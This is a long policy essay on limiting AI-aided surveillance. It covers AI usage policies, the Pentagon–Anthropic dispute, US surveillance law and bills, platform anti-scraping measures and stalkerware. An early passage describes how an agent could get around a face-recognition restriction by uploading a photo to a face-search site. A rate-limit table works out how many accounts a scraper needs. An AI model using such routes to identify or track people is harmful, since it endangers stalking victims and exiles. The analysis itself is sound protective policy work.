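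Anthropic's standard terms let police use Claude for legal research, but not for face recognition, for monitoring people in investigations or for suggesting whom to arrest. Anthropic can agree different terms with some government customers. Its *Usage Policy update* explains that older versions had several exceptions for police back-office and analytical tools, which made it hard to tell what was allowed, and that the company simplified the wording in 2025 without changing the rules. The ban on monitoring applies to a detective looking for a trafficking victim as well as to a security service looking for an organiser. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, Anthropic gives up some valuable uses so that it doesn't have to judge each investigation.

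Older guidance from Anthropic on AI agents also bans using them to operate face-recognition software or websites. Without this ban, an agent that won't recognise a face itself could upload the photo to a service such as FaceCheck.ID and report the results.

### Are the tools neutral?

One objection to all such restrictions is that AI companies shouldn't be held responsible for what their customers do. A street map can guide a burglar as well as an ambulance, and nobody expects mapmakers to vet their readers.

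The objection has some force for general models. Most customers never try to find anyone, and the developer usually lacks the context to tell a worried parent from an abusive one. This is a good argument for narrow restrictions, but makers of other general-purpose products accept limits. Commercial drones, an example from Anderljung and Hazell, have built-in software that makes them hover when they cross certain boundaries, and most owners never notice it.

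The objection is much weaker for products built to find people. Their makers chose that purpose, selected the databases and decided who may buy access. Clearview sells face search to police, while FaceCheck.ID sells it to the general public, and this business decision largely determines whether a stalker can use the product. Aljizawi (2025), in written testimony for Citizen Lab, says that private companies that develop and sell surveillance technology play a critical role in digital transnational repression.

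Anderljung and Hazell go further and say that some tools should not exist. Their example is DeepNude, an app that edited photographs of clothed people to make them look naked. They write that if a tool's harms outweigh its benefits, a restriction that makes it useless is "a blessing, not a curse". Few tools for finding people do so much harm for so little benefit. For most of them, limits on who may buy the tool and what it may search are easier to defend than a ban. An app designed to secretly track a partner's movements would be much closer to DeepNude.

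A customer can turn a general model into a people-finding product by adding instructions and access to the right databases, so the distinction doesn't always hold. Anthropic's policy doesn't exclude any industry as such, but it forbids customers to build or improve tools for the surveillance it prohibits. This rule matters most while a product is being built, because the finished product may no longer need Claude, as with Mali's phone-interception platform.

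## The case for regulating the people who do the watching

A court can judge a search by what the person did with the result, which a developer usually can't see. Some people therefore think the law should regulate the watchers themselves, including stalkers, police officers and government agencies. They don't think platforms or developers should decide who may watch whom.

The same search can be part of a crime or a legitimate investigation. Someone who receives threats from an anonymous account may want to find out who owns it, and would take the same steps as a stalker trying to identify a former partner's account. A law aimed at the user can punish harassment without prohibiting the search. It also applies however the watcher got the information, including from an AI model run on their own computer or a private detective who used no AI.

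### Who has the authority to decide?

In early 2026 the Pentagon ended a contract with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the refusal but objected that "the state of your privacy is being decided by contract negotiations". It wants Congress and the courts to set the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said much the same: "I actually do believe it is Congress's job."

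The Pentagon also appealed to Congress's authority. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", according to Lawfare, a site on national-security law. He said no company could "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise puts an elected government above "unelected private companies", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). But he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, which means a company would still be deciding what the government may have.

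All of them agree that elected lawmakers should make the rules, but they disagree about what a company should do until those rules exist. Michael's argument implies that a supplier should allow whatever is lawful, while EFF thinks a supplier may refuse until Congress acts. EFF's position is more convincing because Congress can still legislate after a company turns down work, whereas requiring companies to do anything lawful lets an agency exploit every gap in the law at once.

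Contracts are a poor substitute for legislation because the people under surveillance have no part in the negotiations and the terms can change quickly. Lawfare reports that OpenAI used social media to announce amendments to its Pentagon deal after a backlash. Lawfare calls this way of governing AI "regulation by contract", and Rozenshtein (2026) calls it "ad hoc haggling" in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*.

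Companies also lack the facts they would need to judge whether surveillance is justified. A judge considering a warrant can require an officer to set out the evidence under oath, whereas a developer sees a prompt and perhaps some data. Altman told his staff that OpenAI does not control how the Pentagon uses its technology in operations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026).

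Even a well-founded refusal may achieve little, because a government can use another supplier or try to force the company to comply. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Lau and Frame, *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and OpenAI made its deal with the government at about the same time. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) mentions reported threats to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president order companies to put government work first. A federal judge later found that the Pentagon had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic, but EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out that the ruling does little about the lack of privacy laws.

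### Stalkers and rogue officers

The main US federal stalking law covers people who use the internet to harass, intimidate or injure someone, or to watch them for one of those purposes. Prosecutors must show a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts. The conduct must also put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or be likely to cause substantial emotional distress. Every state also has a stalking law.

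One search for a former partner's address is therefore unlikely to be a federal crime, but it becomes evidence of one if the searcher goes on to send threats or wait outside the house. Courts can step in earlier with a protective order requiring a named person to stay away from the victim. Breaking the order is usually an offence even if nobody gets hurt.

Police officers who look up an ex-partner on a licence-plate system can face stalking charges like anyone else. The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is less useful against them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a Georgia police sergeant hadn't broken that law when he searched a licence-plate database in return for money. His improper purpose didn't make the search a violation, because he was entitled to use the database. Prosecutors have to rely on other offences, and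 police departments on their own disciplinary rules.

### Warrants, and how agencies avoid them

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. For many searches, police need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of where a customer's phone has been.

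An agency can often buy similar information instead. *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance*, by the US AI policy campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, traces this gap to the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The act stops phone, email and remote-computing providers from disclosing data to the government without legal process, but it doesn't stop them from disclosing it to private companies. It also doesn't cover many phone apps. An app can sell its users' locations to a data broker, which can then sell them to an agency. In 2020 the US military's Special Operations Command bought access to a tracking tool whose data came partly from Muslim prayer and dating apps.

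Agencies have openly used this gap. The Defense Intelligence Agency does not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys. According to a speech in the Congressional Record (2026), FBI Director Kash Patel has confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data. Such purchases used to be less of a threat because a person had to go through the records. Amodei objects that AI can now analyse all the records while the law still treats the purchase as ordinary.

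Public posts have even less protection. Courts have generally found that people have no privacy interest in them, so police can read them without a warrant (Levinson-Waldman and Dyson, *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2022). In 2012 a New York judge compared posting a tweet to screaming it out of a window.

That comparison works for one officer reading one tweet, but much less well for ABTShield, a monitoring tool that sent Los Angeles police about 70,000 tweets a day during a 2020 trial. Levinson-Waldman has argued that recent court decisions, taken together, support constitutional protection when the government collects and keeps large amounts of personal information. If courts accepted that argument, an agency might need a warrant to compile a file on someone even though anyone could read each post in it.

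Germany's Federal Constitutional Court adopted a similar principle in February 2023, when it ruled on laws that let police in Hesse and Hamburg use software to search and link separate databases. Hesse was already using a product from the US company Palantir. The court held that such analysis can intrude on people's privacy even if the police obtained all the data lawfully, because combining it reveals new things about those people. The most intrusive kinds of analysis therefore need their own justification, such as a sufficiently specific danger to someone's life or liberty. The court struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. Hesse did so and kept the software.

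The German approach limits what an agency may infer from data, which is the part of surveillance that AI has changed most. US law mainly regulates how an agency gets data, and an agency that has bought a million location records faces few constitutional limits on what it may use software to infer from them.

### Proposals to limit monitoring of posts

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (October 2026) recommends that Congress ban federally funded law-enforcement agencies from buying or using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech. Sentiment analysis sorts posts by attitude, for example as positive, negative or threatening. The funding condition would extend the ban to many local police forces.

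The group objects mainly that such tools single people out for their views when they have done nothing suspicious. In 2021 the US Postal Service tracked posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G on Parler and Telegram, two services popular with the American right. In 2025 ICE sought contractors to classify social-media posts by sentiment, and the State Department announced it would use AI to examine student-visa holders' accounts. Since both left and right have been targets, the proposal could attract support from both parties.

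An agency could still do a lot of monitoring under such a ban. For example, it could use software to list everyone who posted from a protest, because that doesn't require judging anyone's attitude. Congress would have to say how many people make up a "whole population", since an agency might claim that 5,000 members of an exile community are too few. The ban might also not cover the State Department's visa checks, because it applies to law-enforcement agencies.

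Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would ban AI-aided mass surveillance of Americans, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. The Pentagon says its guidelines already prohibit this, but it can change them without asking Congress. Senate Democrats saw the annual defence bill as the right place for such limits, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026).

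The Preventing AI Censorship Act would let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their right to free speech. Rep. Hageman's office announced the bill in June in *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). The bill is one of the few proposals that would hold individual officials liable, but because it is aimed at censorship, someone whose posts an agency only read and filed might have no claim.

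### The bills on bought data

Congress has mostly debated government purchases of data alongside Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages those foreigners receive from Americans. The FBI searched this material for Americans 3.4 million times in 2021, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

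The Government Surveillance Reform Act would renew Section 702 for four years and require a warrant for such searches, except in emergencies. It would also ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers, according to a summary from Rep. Lofgren's office. Its sponsors introduced it in both chambers, and the Senate version was in the Judiciary Committee in April 2026 with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. The SAFE Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Mike Lee, also addresses both problems, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*. A rival bill, the Foreign Intelligence Accountability Act, would have extended Section 702 for three years without a warrant requirement, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant*.

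Reformers came close in 2024, when a House amendment to require warrants failed on a 212–212 tie. The House passed a separate bill against buying data, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate stopped it. The text of the new reform act in the U.S. Congress record includes a part with the same name.

Section 702 expired in June 2026 without a deal, although existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on 20 November that the leading Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew Section 702 by the end of the year. Senator Ron Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the defence bill.

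Even under the broadest of these bills, an agency barred from buying data could still copy public posts itself and give them to a model.

### Harm that has already happened

Criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done. Brett Dadig, the chatbot user who pleaded guilty to stalking, had threatened 11 women by the time the law intervened. The prospect of prison deters some people, but probably not the most obsessive stalkers. A protective order is useless until the victim knows whom to name in it.

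Police also have to find out who ran the search. A victim sees only the result, such as a letter sent to a new address, and the address may have come from a face-search site, a chatbot or a mutual friend. If the stalker used an online service, its records may identify the account, but if the stalker ran the tool on their own computer, the only record may be there. Enforcing the law against users therefore often depends on companies keeping logs, so companies would still need some duties under this approach.

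Victims of government surveillance have even less evidence that they were watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the journalists, lawyers and activists who brought it couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications, or was about to. An exile would face a similar problem in proving that an agency had fed their posts into a model.

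### Governments that authorise themselves

A government that writes its own rules can make its surveillance legal, and an agency can interpret its rules loosely. In 2024 Congress required FBI staff to get a lawyer's approval before searching Section 702 data for Americans. Within months, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Justice Department discovered that the FBI was using a filter that bypassed the safeguards. The FBI gave up the filter, but less than two years later the *New York Times* reported that the bureau had a new tool with the same function. Oversight by the department's lawyers caught the first breach but didn't prevent a second one.

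O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive branch obtain congressional approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congress, rather than the agency that wants the tool, would decide whether to allow surveillance before it starts. The requirement would work only if Congress were willing to refuse approval.

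Such laws are largely unable to reach foreign governments because of the immunity and limits on jurisdiction that Anstis and Michaelsen describe. Prosecutors can sometimes charge a private investigator whom a foreign government hires locally, but they are unlikely to arrest an analyst who never leaves that government's territory. According to Citizen Lab, Anstis and Michaelsen add that this impunity is a failure of enforcement and also exposes weaknesses in how democracies protect the people who flee to them.

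Supporters of regulating the watchers reply that company rules fail against such governments too, as Anthropic's ban did in the Mali case. A government can also order platforms within its borders to hand over their users' data.

The reply is persuasive for a government watching its own residents, but less so for one watching exiles. An American stalking law has no practical effect on an analyst in China. But a Chinese security bureau also has no legal power to make Anthropic reopen a banned account or make Reddit lift a rate limit. It can switch to another model or look for an older copy of the posts, though this takes time and may make its results less accurate.

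## How far data platforms can stop bulk collection

A foreign security bureau can't order Reddit to lift a rate limit, but the limit protects exiles only if it keeps the bureau from copying their posts. The best evidence on whether platforms can prevent such copying comes from their dealings with companies that sell monitoring tools to police. Facebook and Twitter (now X) began cutting off such companies in 2016 and have since sued some of them.

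### How a platform limits copying

A platform first decides what to show people who haven't signed in. If anyone can view a profile without signing in, the platform knows little about the visitor beyond a network address. A login wall requires visitors to sign in, which ties every request to an account. Stalkers and surveillance contractors can open accounts too, so the wall is useful mainly because it lets the platform count each account's requests and ban accounts.

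A platform can cap how many requests each account or IP address makes. Caps on IP addresses have to be fairly loose, because everyone in a university residence or on a mobile network may seem to share one. Caps on accounts can be tighter, since hardly anyone reads 1,000 profiles a day.

Collectors respond by spreading their requests, so platforms also look for behaviour that is rare among real users. An account might open profiles at a steady pace all night, or never post anything. This detection also flags ordinary users, so platforms often ask a suspicious account to pass a check before banning it. Some collectors still get through. *Leading the Fight Against Scraping-for-Hire* (Romero, 2023) describes how the surveillance company Voyager Labs used computers and networks in several countries to hide its activity, even when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put its fake accounts through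 such checks.

Many platforms also offer an application programming interface (API), an official way for other companies' software to request and copy posts directly. The platform decides how much data each developer can export. Twitter's broadest level of access let paying developers filter tweets as people posted them and search back to the first tweet, in 2006, according to Levinson-Waldman and Dyson of the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute.

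Platforms vet these developers, but they rely heavily on what the developers tell them. Since July 2018, anyone wanting to use Twitter's API has had to apply, describe the intended use and disclose whether a government body would get the data. Meta had developers confirm each year that they were following its rules, but it asked directly about surveillance only in a separate assessment, typically for developers who wanted more sensitive data. Levinson-Waldman and Dyson couldn't establish what Meta would do if it found that a developer had lied.

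### The arithmetic of a rate limit

Suppose a collector wants to copy a million profiles, and loading each one with its posts and photos takes five requests, for a total of five million. If the platform limits each account to 1,000 requests a day, one account would need 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, but 500 accounts would need ten days.

| Accounts the collector controls | Cap of 1,000 requests a day | Cap of 100 requests a day |
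|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 days | 50,000 days |
| 500 | 10 days | 100 days |
| 5,000 | 1 day | 10 days |
| 38,000 | Less than a day | Less than two days |

If a platform makes its per-account cap ten times stricter, a collector needs ten times as many accounts to finish in the same time. How much this helps depends on how hard it is to open accounts and keep them open. A cap with no check on new accounts does little to stop an organised collector.

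Limits hinder continuous monitoring more than one-time copying. To check the same million profiles every day under the higher cap, the collector would need to keep 5,000 accounts working throughout. If the platform closed 5% of them each day, the collector would have to open 250 new ones daily. Each batch of new accounts also gives the platform another chance to spot a pattern.

Someone who already has a list of targets needs far fewer requests than someone collecting profiles in bulk. A government could copy the profiles of 1,000 known dissidents in five days with a single account. A stalker reading one profile makes five requests and never reaches the request limit.

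The last row of the table uses a figure from a real case. MediaPost's *Meta Sues Analytics Company Voyager Labs Over Data Scraping* reports Meta's allegation that Voyager used more than 38,000 fake Facebook accounts to copy data from over 600,000 users, or about 16 users per account. Voyager took friends lists, photos and comments as well as posts, so it probably made more than five requests for each user. Even at 50 requests per user, spread evenly across the accounts, each account would have made about 800 requests in total, so a cap of 1,000 a day would not have stopped any of them.

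A better test would compare how much a collector gathered before and after a platform tightened its limits. The Voyager figures can't replace that test because they cover only accounts that Meta eventually caught. They don't show how many similar accounts Meta missed, or how many profiles Voyager would have copied if Meta had done nothing.

### Cutting off Geofeedia

Geofeedia sold police a tool for searching social-media posts by place. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sent public-records requests to 63 California law-enforcement agencies and learned from them how Geofeedia got its data. Matt Cagle of the ACLU describes emails in which Geofeedia's staff told police about the company's special access to Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. One email promoted a feature that had covered the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, "with great success".

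The ACLU took its findings to the companies before publishing them on 11 October 2016. Instagram then cut off Geofeedia's access to public posts, and Facebook ended its access to a feed of public posts sorted by topic, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product*. Twitter had taken some steps but kept the business relationship. On the day the ACLU published, Twitter suspended Geofeedia's commercial access and credited the ACLU's report in a statement. Facebook said Geofeedia had broken its terms, according to *Firm linked to social media surveillance loses data access (Update)* (2016).

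Nicole Ozer of the ACLU of California objected that the platforms should not have needed a civil-liberties group to tell them how developers were using their data. In Engadget's *ACLU* (2016), she calls for strong public policies and thorough audits. The platforms had approved Geofeedia's access, so they did not have to detect disguised scraping and could have examined how it advertised its product.

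In November 2016, Twitter announced that developers could not let police, or anyone else, use its data for surveillance. Facebook followed in March 2017 with a ban that also covered Instagram but didn't define surveillance. Facebook's terms did not specify until 2020 that surveillance includes processing data about people, groups or events for law enforcement or national security.

Losing official access can seriously hurt a small company. In October 2016 Twitter also cut off Snaptrends, which mapped posts for police. Less than two weeks later, a local news site reported that Snaptrends had laid off its entire staff and closed. But in 2022 Snaptrends was advertising social-media data collection again.

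### Monitoring tools after the bans

In 2022, Levinson-Waldman and Dyson found at least six monitoring tools, including Snaptrends, that still used data from Facebook, Instagram or Twitter and held police contracts. They couldn't tell whether each tool used an API or scraped the sites. The difference matters because a platform can close an API account whenever it decides to, but has to find a scraper before it can block it.

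Enforcement was often slow and hard for outsiders to see. ABTShield, the tool that sent Los Angeles police about 70,000 tweets a day, finished its trial there in November 2020. Twitter told the *Guardian* in December 2021 that it had closed the developer's account, and the public might never have learned this if a reporter hadn't asked. Levinson-Waldman and Dyson found no comprehensive record of which companies the platforms had penalised.

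In December 2021, Meta removed about 200 accounts linked to Cobwebs, the company that made Tangles. The removal may have reduced what Tangles could collect from Facebook, but ICE was still paying for the product in 2025.

Twitter never limited Dataminr, the monitoring company with the best access to its data. As an official partner, Dataminr received every public tweet. In 2020 it sent Minneapolis police alerts with the locations and images of people protesting the killing of George Floyd. Twitter maintained that these alerts didn't break its rules. One of its executives had defined surveillance as the continuing monitoring of specific people and organisations, which leaves out alerts about whoever is at a protest.

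Twitter's developer agreement of October 2022 prohibited monitoring protests "unless approved by Twitter". A platform can therefore have a strict rule in its terms and still sell the same data to a company that supplies police. This weakens the case for platform responsibility, which depends on platforms wanting to withhold data from those who would use it for surveillance.

The market has kept growing. 404 Media's *The 200+ Sites an ICE Surveillance Contractor is Monitoring* describes a leaked list of sites from which the company ShadowDragon pulls data, including Bluesky, OnlyFans and several Meta platforms. ShadowDragon's tool, SocialNet, lets an analyst enter a name, alias or phone number and see the target's friends, interests and pictures. It collects publicly available data, so the sites on the list didn't necessarily agree to the collection. In September 2025 a five-year ICE contract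 for another tool, Zignal Labs, became public. Zignal advertises that it analyses more than eight billion posts a day, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025).

After the ShadowDragon leak, the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, asked 30 technology companies to block tools like SocialNet, regularly publish the scraping attempts they detect, and make privacy the default setting (CyberInsider, *Mozilla calls for action to stop surveillance firms data scraping*). Publishing the attempts would give outsiders some idea of whether a platform was enforcing its rules, though it wouldn't block anyone. Private defaults would help even against a stalker who makes only five requests, as long as the target hasn't accepted the stalker as a contact.

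### Scraping with and without an account

When a ban fails, a platform can sue. US courts have supported platforms more when a scraper used accounts than when it copied pages anyone could open.

In the best-known case, LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ Labs from copying public profiles. hiQ used them to tell employers which workers might soon leave. Judge Edward Chen in California sided with hiQ on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and an appeals court agreed with him twice. He later ruled for LinkedIn on its claim that hiQ had breached the contract in its terms of service. Copying public pages therefore seemed unlikely to count as hacking, but a platform could still forbid it in its terms.

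In January 2024, Judge Chen made it harder for platforms to enforce their terms against scrapers when he ruled in Meta's case against Bright Data, one of the world's largest scraping companies. Until then, scrapers that knowingly ignored a site's terms had generally lost in court, according to McCarthy's *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*. Chen found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and held that Meta's terms bound only people who were using their accounts. Facebook's 2009 terms had covered anyone who visited the site, "whether or not you are a registered member", but Meta had since removed that clause, and Chen inferred that it had done so deliberately.

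A platform might get a different result by restoring such a clause, and McCarthy leaves open whether other courts would follow Chen. No appeals court settled the matter, because Meta, a former Bright Data customer, dropped the case the next month. *Facebook Drops Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Against Bright Data (Guest Blog Post)* (2024) speculates that Meta did so because it wanted large amounts of other people's data to train AI and feared that a victory over scrapers would be used against it.

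Scrapers who get past a login wall are in a weaker legal position. In 2022 BrandTotal, which collected data about advertising on Facebook, agreed to a permanent injunction. *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd. et al* (2022) cites the anti-hacking law and BrandTotal's use of fake or purchased accounts to reach password-protected pages. A login wall is therefore useful legally as well as technically, even if a collector can get an account.

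Meta's suit against Voyager, filed in January 2023, also concerned fake accounts. A judge let it proceed, and the companies settled in December 2024. Voyager accepted a permanent injunction and paid Meta an undisclosed sum. It also has to delete the data it took from Meta, according to MediaPost's *Analytics Company Voyager Labs Settles Scraping Battle With Meta*. This is a good outcome for Meta's users, but it came nearly two years after the suit began and more than five years after Los Angeles police first tried a Voyager product. The settlement doesn't bind police departments that already hold reports based on the data. It covers only Facebook and Instagram, although Meta said Voyager had also scraped Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and Telegram.

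### Posts that leak through search engines

A forum can block scrapers from its own pages, but they can still copy its posts from search engine results. In a 2025 lawsuit, Reddit accused SerpApi, a small company that copies and sells Google's search results, of taking Reddit posts this way and supplying them to the AI search company Perplexity.

Reddit's data scraping case relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted work. At the end of July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, but Reddit still has to prove its claims.

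Google brought a similar suit against SerpApi in California and has done worse. In July a judge permanently dismissed its claim over ordinary search results, and on 9 November she dismissed the rest, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google had 21 days to file a new version. In July the judge found that Google hadn't plausibly claimed to be acting for the copyright owners whose work appeared in its results, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*.

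Copyright is an awkward way to protect people from surveillance, even if Reddit wins. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, points out that users own the copyright in their Reddit posts. Copyright also protects how someone expresses facts, not the facts themselves. A watcher usually wants the facts, such as where a person works and which protests they attended.

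### WhatsApp and NSO Group

The longest court fight between a platform and a surveillance company is over spyware that takes data from people's phones, not over scraping. In May 2019 the Israeli company NSO Group used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to install its Pegasus spyware on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued that October.

WhatsApp won its case against NSO on almost every point. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and California computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation, and permanently barred NSO from using WhatsApp or targeting its users. She refused to suspend the injunction while NSO appealed.

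In June 2026 Meta said that WhatsApp had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links. WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, and on 16 October she refused. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) explains that she found WhatsApp had not proved a violation of the injunction by "clear and convincing evidence", the standard for contempt, but did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

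WhatsApp's evidence was a statement from one Meta investigator, who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO through registration patterns, device information and connections to servers NSO was known to control. He withheld the details because WhatsApp feared they would help spyware companies avoid detection. Hamilton called withholding them a "calculated risk". *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights group Access Now as saying that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

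Krapiva's warning has some merit, but a court can't punish a company based on a method that nobody else may check. A judge can keep evidence from the public, though the accused company's lawyers will normally need to see it. The same problem would arise if a platform accused a scraping company of returning under other names.

WhatsApp can still close accounts it suspects under the ruling, since a platform can generally do that without proving anything to a judge. But NSO faces no penalty for the 23 accounts. The injunction remains in force, and NSO has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal challenges the findings of liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

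### Who else loses access

Researchers and journalists often copy posts in bulk too. A team documenting a harassment campaign against exiles may need thousands of posts from hundreds of accounts, and its scraper will look much like a monitoring company's.

Platforms have already cut off several sources of data that such teams relied on. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its API, and large-volume access reportedly cost $42,000 a month or more. Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive of its posts that many academic studies had used. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which newsrooms had used to track how public posts spread. In 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive.

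Reddit had a financial motive as well as a privacy one for restricting access to its posts. It sells Google access in a deal reportedly worth about $60 million a year, and free copies would reduce what it can charge. Masnick describes such restrictions as a "toll booth" on the open web, aimed mainly at AI companies, that also locks out everyone else.

Charging for data is a poor way to prevent surveillance, because agencies like ICE can afford a commercial feed. It may instead exclude people who investigate monitoring companies, such as doctoral students who can't afford the feed, while the companies keep buying. A platform that restricts access to protect its users would also refuse to sell to surveillance companies, but Twitter sold data to Dataminr.

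Login walls also block ordinary readers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the Bright Data ruling, notes that he can't see much of what is on Instagram and TikTok because he hasn't installed either app. If courts protect only what is behind a password, platforms have a reason to put more content there, including public warnings and officials' statements that people without accounts may need to read.

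Platforms could reduce the harm by giving approved researchers their own access, with a named institution responsible for how they use the data. Platforms would have to check applicants more carefully than they checked Geofeedia, since a monitoring company can also describe its work as research.

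## What app stores, cloud providers and phone systems can do

A monitoring company that gets posts despite a data platform's controls still has to run its software somewhere and deliver it to customers. A stalker who wants to read an ex-partner's messages needs an app that will run on the ex-partner's phone. Tool hosts, such as app stores and cloud providers, can remove the tool or cut off the company behind it. A phone's operating system can also warn the person being watched, who otherwise might never find out. US law protects hosts from much of the liability for what others put on their services, so they have mostly taken these steps by choice.

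### Stalkerware in the app stores

Stalkerware is software that secretly monitors a phone and sends its user's messages, calls or location to someone else. Google banned it from the Play Store in October 2020. But Android also lets people install apps from websites, which is called sideloading, and an abusive partner often has enough access to the victim's phone to sideload stalkerware.

*Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) analysed 8,428 samples of Android stalkerware collected up to December 2022. About 79% of them first appeared after 2020, so the ban didn't stop people from making stalkerware. Each sample is one version of an app, so the figure doesn't show whether the number of victims rose or fell. Many of the makers sell directly from their own websites.

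Google has also restricted what Android apps can do, with little effect on the samples in the study. Android 11, for example, limited apps' access to phone numbers, but 136 of the 335 samples designed for that version or later still logged calls. The abuser usually has the phone in hand during installation and can grant any permission the app requests. Jadhav and colleagues also found apps that only gave instructions for installing stalkerware and turning off the phone's warnings. These apps requested no permissions, so an automated scan would have little to detect.

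The study doesn't cover Android 14 and later, which restrict how sideloaded apps use accessibility services. These services read the screen and press buttons for disabled people, but stalkerware uses them to read chats. The researchers expect the restrictions to have a significant effect.

Stores find it hard to exclude monitoring apps because many have a legitimate use. An app that lets a mother track her daughter can also let a man track his wife. Google allows monitoring apps for parents and employers if they stay visible to the phone's user. Theft-recovery apps are even harder to judge because they need to be hidden from thieves, who would delete them.

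Makers also choose how to describe their products. In 2014 US prosecutors charged the makers of StealthGenie, a spying app. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) cites research suggesting that the case led some companies to advertise to parents and employers instead of people who suspected a partner of cheating. A store's reviewers can check what an app does and what its maker says it is for, but they can't tell whose phone it will be installed on.

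Maier and colleagues compared 20 parental-control apps from the Play Store with 20 that people had to sideload. The sideloaded apps had fewer safeguards against misuse and hid themselves on the phone. Eight of them matched known technical signs of stalkerware, half had no privacy policy, and three sent sensitive data unencrypted. The store's rules may explain the difference, or makers of covert apps may avoid the store. In either case, a woman whose partner installs an app from the store is more likely to notice it than a sideloaded one.

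The sideloaded apps weren't hard to find. The researchers searched Google for phrases a worried parent might type, and each of the 20 apps they chose had a website among the million most visited in the world. Eleven had no free version or trial and cost between €23 and €60. Removing an app from the store may therefore deter someone acting on impulse, but a determined stalker can buy it elsewhere.

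Removal works better on iPhones because Apple controls how people install apps and sideloading is much rarer. The European Union now requires Apple to allow apps from outside its store, which may weaken that control. App stores have even less power over AI tools that run in a web browser. FaceCheck.ID, for example, can sell face searches to the public without being in any store.

### Code and model repositories

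GitHub, the largest code repository, bans the use of its service in direct support of unlawful attacks, but since 2021 its rules have expressly allowed security tools usable for either attack or defence. For years it has hosted Sherlock, a free program that checks hundreds of sites for a username. Investigators use Sherlock to trace fraudsters, and a stalker can use it to find someone's other accounts. A rule about attacks is poorly suited to such a tool, because copying public pages doesn't involve breaking into anything.

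In 2019 GitHub removed copies of the fake-nude app DeepNude under its ban on obscene content. That rule gave it clearer grounds than it would have for removing a people-finder.

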